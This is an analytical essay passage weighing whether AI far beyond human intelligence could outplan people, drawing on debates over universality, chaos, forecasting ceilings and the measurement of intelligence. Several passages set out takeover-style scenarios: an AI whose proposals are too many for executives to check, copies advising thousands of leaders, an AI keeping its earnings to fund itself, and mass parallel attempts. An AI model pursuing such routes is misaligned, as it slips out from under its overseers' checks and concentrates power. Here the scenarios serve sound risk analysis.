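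Barak and Edelman expect no great leap from intelligence beyond the human range, because of a property of computers called universality. Once a computer passes a fairly low level of complexity, it can calculate anything that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. They think people passed a similar threshold long ago, and that what humanity achieves now depends more on its total resources than on any one mind. Critics objected that two universal computers can differ enormously in speed, which matters when a contest has a deadline. Barak answered that people would have fast computers too.

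This answer works only if people can use what their tools produce. A chief executive who works ten hours a day and needs half an hour to check each proposal can check 20 a day. If her AI advisers make 500 a day, she must either ignore the other 480, which slows the company down, or approve them on trust, which means the AI is mostly running it.

A more technical reply concerned chaos. The weather stays within a certain range, so long-range forecasts fall back on the average, but wealth and technology have grown for centuries and are probably still far from any physical limit. A strategist who can't predict the next ten years can still expect more money, better tools and more allies to help. Barak answered that steady growth is the predictable part, which simple rules predict as well as complicated ones, and that the rest is noise. That may be true of an economy's total growth, but total growth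 doesn't determine who benefits. Every coffee roaster in a town may correctly expect sales there to rise by 3% a year, while the one that sells subscriptions gets most of the increase.

The reply that seems hardest to answer is that a superior mind could choose short plans. If its advantage is large over a few days but vanishes over ten years, it can try to win something within days, then plan again from a stronger position. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay commented that an AI needs to find only one strategy with a large advantage. Marcellus likewise needed only one way into Syracuse. Critics gave hacking as an example of a short plan. Barak replied that defenders would also use AI to find and fix weaknesses, so the balance need not shift towards attackers. His reply is plausible when defenders know what they have to protect, but less reassuring when an AI makes a move they have not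 considered.

The argument from chaos is a good reason to doubt plans that depend on many exact predictions, but a much weaker reason to think that no better strategies exist, because inventive strategies are often simple. Selling subscriptions, spending the silver on ships and attacking Napoleon's marshals instead of Napoleon each take one sentence to explain, and none required forecasting events years ahead.

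### Irreducible error

In 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more testable claim. They think people already perform many tasks about as well as anyone could, because most of the remaining error comes from chance and no amount of skill can remove it.

Forecasting shows how this works. Researchers often score a forecast by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. If an event's true probability is p and the forecast is f, the average score is

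p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election. A perfect forecaster says 0.7 and gets an average Brier score of 0.21. A slightly worse one says 0.6 and gets 0.22. No forecaster can average below 0.21, so unlimited skill would improve the second forecaster's score by only 0.01.

But what counts as irreducible depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose private polls would reveal whether the candidate's chance is 90% or 50%, and the two are equally likely. A perfect forecaster who has seen the polls scores 0.17 on average. Better information improves the score four times as much here as better judgment does, and an AI might get that information by reading far more than a person can.

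Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. The best current test comes from the forecasting platform Metaculus, where *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

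| Season | AI team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from chance. But professionals took the top four places when Wilson ranked individual people and AI systems together.

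The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that, on another benchmark, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair. The institute itself warns that its comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

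Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters receive the current market price with each of these questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the forecasters did worse than that price and that no forecaster, including the superforecasters, reliably beat it. A system could therefore come close to the best people on these questions by copying the price.

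People who follow the field have mostly moved towards expecting AI to catch up with the best human forecasters. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, thought by August 2026 that language models were close, after arguing a year earlier that they couldn't compete (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). At the time, AI systems held five of the top ten places in a public tournament, including first. In July, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that the very best human forecasters were still slightly ahead but would lose that lead in about six months.

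*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. That is premature for forecasting, because they predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than people, and so far it has only matched them. A shared ceiling would produce equal scores. But the AI team closed nearly all of a 20-point gap in about a year, and there is no obvious reason for it to stop exactly at human level. If its score stays near 0 for several more seasons while the underlying models improve, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about the ceiling. The change from spring to summer 2026 was too small to show whether they are.

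Even a firm ceiling on forecasting would only partly limit strategy. Tournament forecasters predict events they can't influence, while a strategist can cause events or make them matter less. A shop owner whose customers have paid for three months in advance has less need to predict next week's sales accurately.

Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Barak and Edelman are also sceptical about manipulation, and say that a person's much greater intelligence is little help in talking a dog out of a bone. Critics replied that people do get bones away from dogs by distracting them or offering something better, which another dog could hardly do. Strategists can often use the same methods. Cortés had gold to offer Narváez's soldiers, so he didn't have to persuade them to act against their interests.

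### Whether intelligence has a ceiling

In March 2026 the AI researcher François Chollet, who specialises in measuring what AI systems can do, suggested that intelligence as a whole has a limit. He describes intelligence as a conversion ratio, which roughly means how much a mind can learn from given information, and no mind can learn more than the information contains. On this view, increasing intelligence is like making a ball rounder, and once the ball is nearly round, further work makes little difference. Chollet thinks that intelligent people are already close to the limit. Machines would also be faster and have better memories, but he thinks people can get most of these benefits from tools.

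Any fixed set of information limits what can be concluded from it. Nobody has measured how far below that limit human intelligence is in general, but in some fields people are clearly well below it. Chess players can see the whole position, yet most masters missed a three-move checkmate that they were able to find. In 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about polynomials that mathematicians had failed to settle for 87 years, even with computers for most of that time. The disproof needed no new observations of the world. Strategists usually have much less complete information than mathematicians, so they may be closer to the limit of what they could conclude from it.

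Even if intelligence had a low ceiling, an AI would still have other advantages. People take decades to become experienced strategists, but anyone with enough computers can run a thousand copies of an AI. The copies can also work much faster than people, so a shop owner who reviews her prices every Monday might face a rival that reviews its whole business every minute.

An AI could also use more data. Much of a company's knowledge consists of small habits spread among its employees, who may not notice them and couldn't explain them all. A system that read every sales record and watched every machine might find patterns that nobody in the company could describe. This doesn't require more than human intelligence, so evidence about IQ can't show how much it would matter. But more copies don't automatically give better judgment. In Wilson's results, a team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.1 against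 the professionals, far worse than the team of the best ten.

### Objections to a single scale

A mind can be "far above" the human range only if minds can be ranked on a scale of intelligence. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues against a single scale. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject one, arguing that people extend their intelligence with tools, including AI.

IQ can't provide a scale for minds beyond the human range, because it ranks people against each other. On a bell curve, a score of 200 would belong to about 1 person in 76 billion, which is nearly ten times the world's population. A score of 1,000 would be meaningless. General intelligence is also a pattern in people's test scores. AI models' creativity scores show a similar pattern, but it comes from comparing models with one another. Compared with people, models have very uneven abilities. In 2026, AI proved theorems that no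 mathematician had been able to prove, yet it only matched professional forecasters.

Given this objection, researchers can't safely extend the straight line for patents to an "IQ of 300", or assume that a plateau in some human ability would apply to a mind with a different mixture of strengths. But the objection doesn't make AI a less dangerous opponent, because a system with no meaningful IQ could still be far better than people at the particular abilities a contest requires.

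Narayanan and Kapoor would rather ask about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Their approach helps answer whether an agent that finds a strategy could carry it out. It leaves open whether better strategies exist and whether greater intelligence would find them, and both affect how much power an AI could gain.

### Which human limits an AI would share

Much of the evidence about people concerns obstacles that stop an able person from acting on an idea. Whether an AI would face them too depends on the obstacle and on how many copies of the AI are running.

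An AI would at first depend on others for office, as people do, because even a thousand copies can't appoint themselves to a board or a cabinet. Barak argued in the discussion that people choose leaders partly for sharing their interests, so an AI candidate would have to be much better than a human one to overcome their suspicion. Critics replied that an AI could work through an officeholder who wants the success its help brings. Copies make this easier, because an AI could advise thousands of leaders at once, while a human adviser can work closely with only a few. The leaders would keep the formal power to refuse, but they would have less and less time to check each piece of advice.

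A new AI system, like a human newcomer, can't earn ten years' worth of trust in six months. But copies of a system share a reputation. If one copy has managed a bakery's accounts honestly for three years, a bakery in another town has some reason to trust the next copy. This also makes the trust fragile, because one copy caught stealing would cast suspicion on all the others, whereas people who conspire can hope that others will blame only the one who was caught.

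Money would limit an AI as it limited the roaster, who had an original idea but still needed $50,000 for the warehouse. The AI would also need computers, a bank account and somebody willing to sign the contract. Today an AI's earnings normally go to the company or person running it. If it could keep them, the limit would weaken quickly. A thousand copies that each earned $50 a day after costs would make the $50,000 in one day, though they might lower their own wages if they all offered the same service.

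An AI would differ most from a person in the number of attempts it could make. Few generals or founders get as many as 20 serious attempts. A thousand copies of an AI could each advise a different shop, and if an idea had a 10% chance of working in each one, it would succeed in about 100. All the copies could then adopt whatever had worked. Even a small edge becomes fairly reliable over many attempts. A player who wins 52% of even-money bets has a 43% chance of being ahead after ten bets, but an 89% chance after a thousand.

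These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that a failure does little harm. Copies of one model may all miss the same possibility, in which case a thousand attempts are hardly more likely to succeed than one. Some contests also allow only one attempt, because a failed surprise warns the opponent. An AI could test a thousand pricing schemes in a thousand towns, but it could not try to deceive the same government a thousand times without the government noticing.
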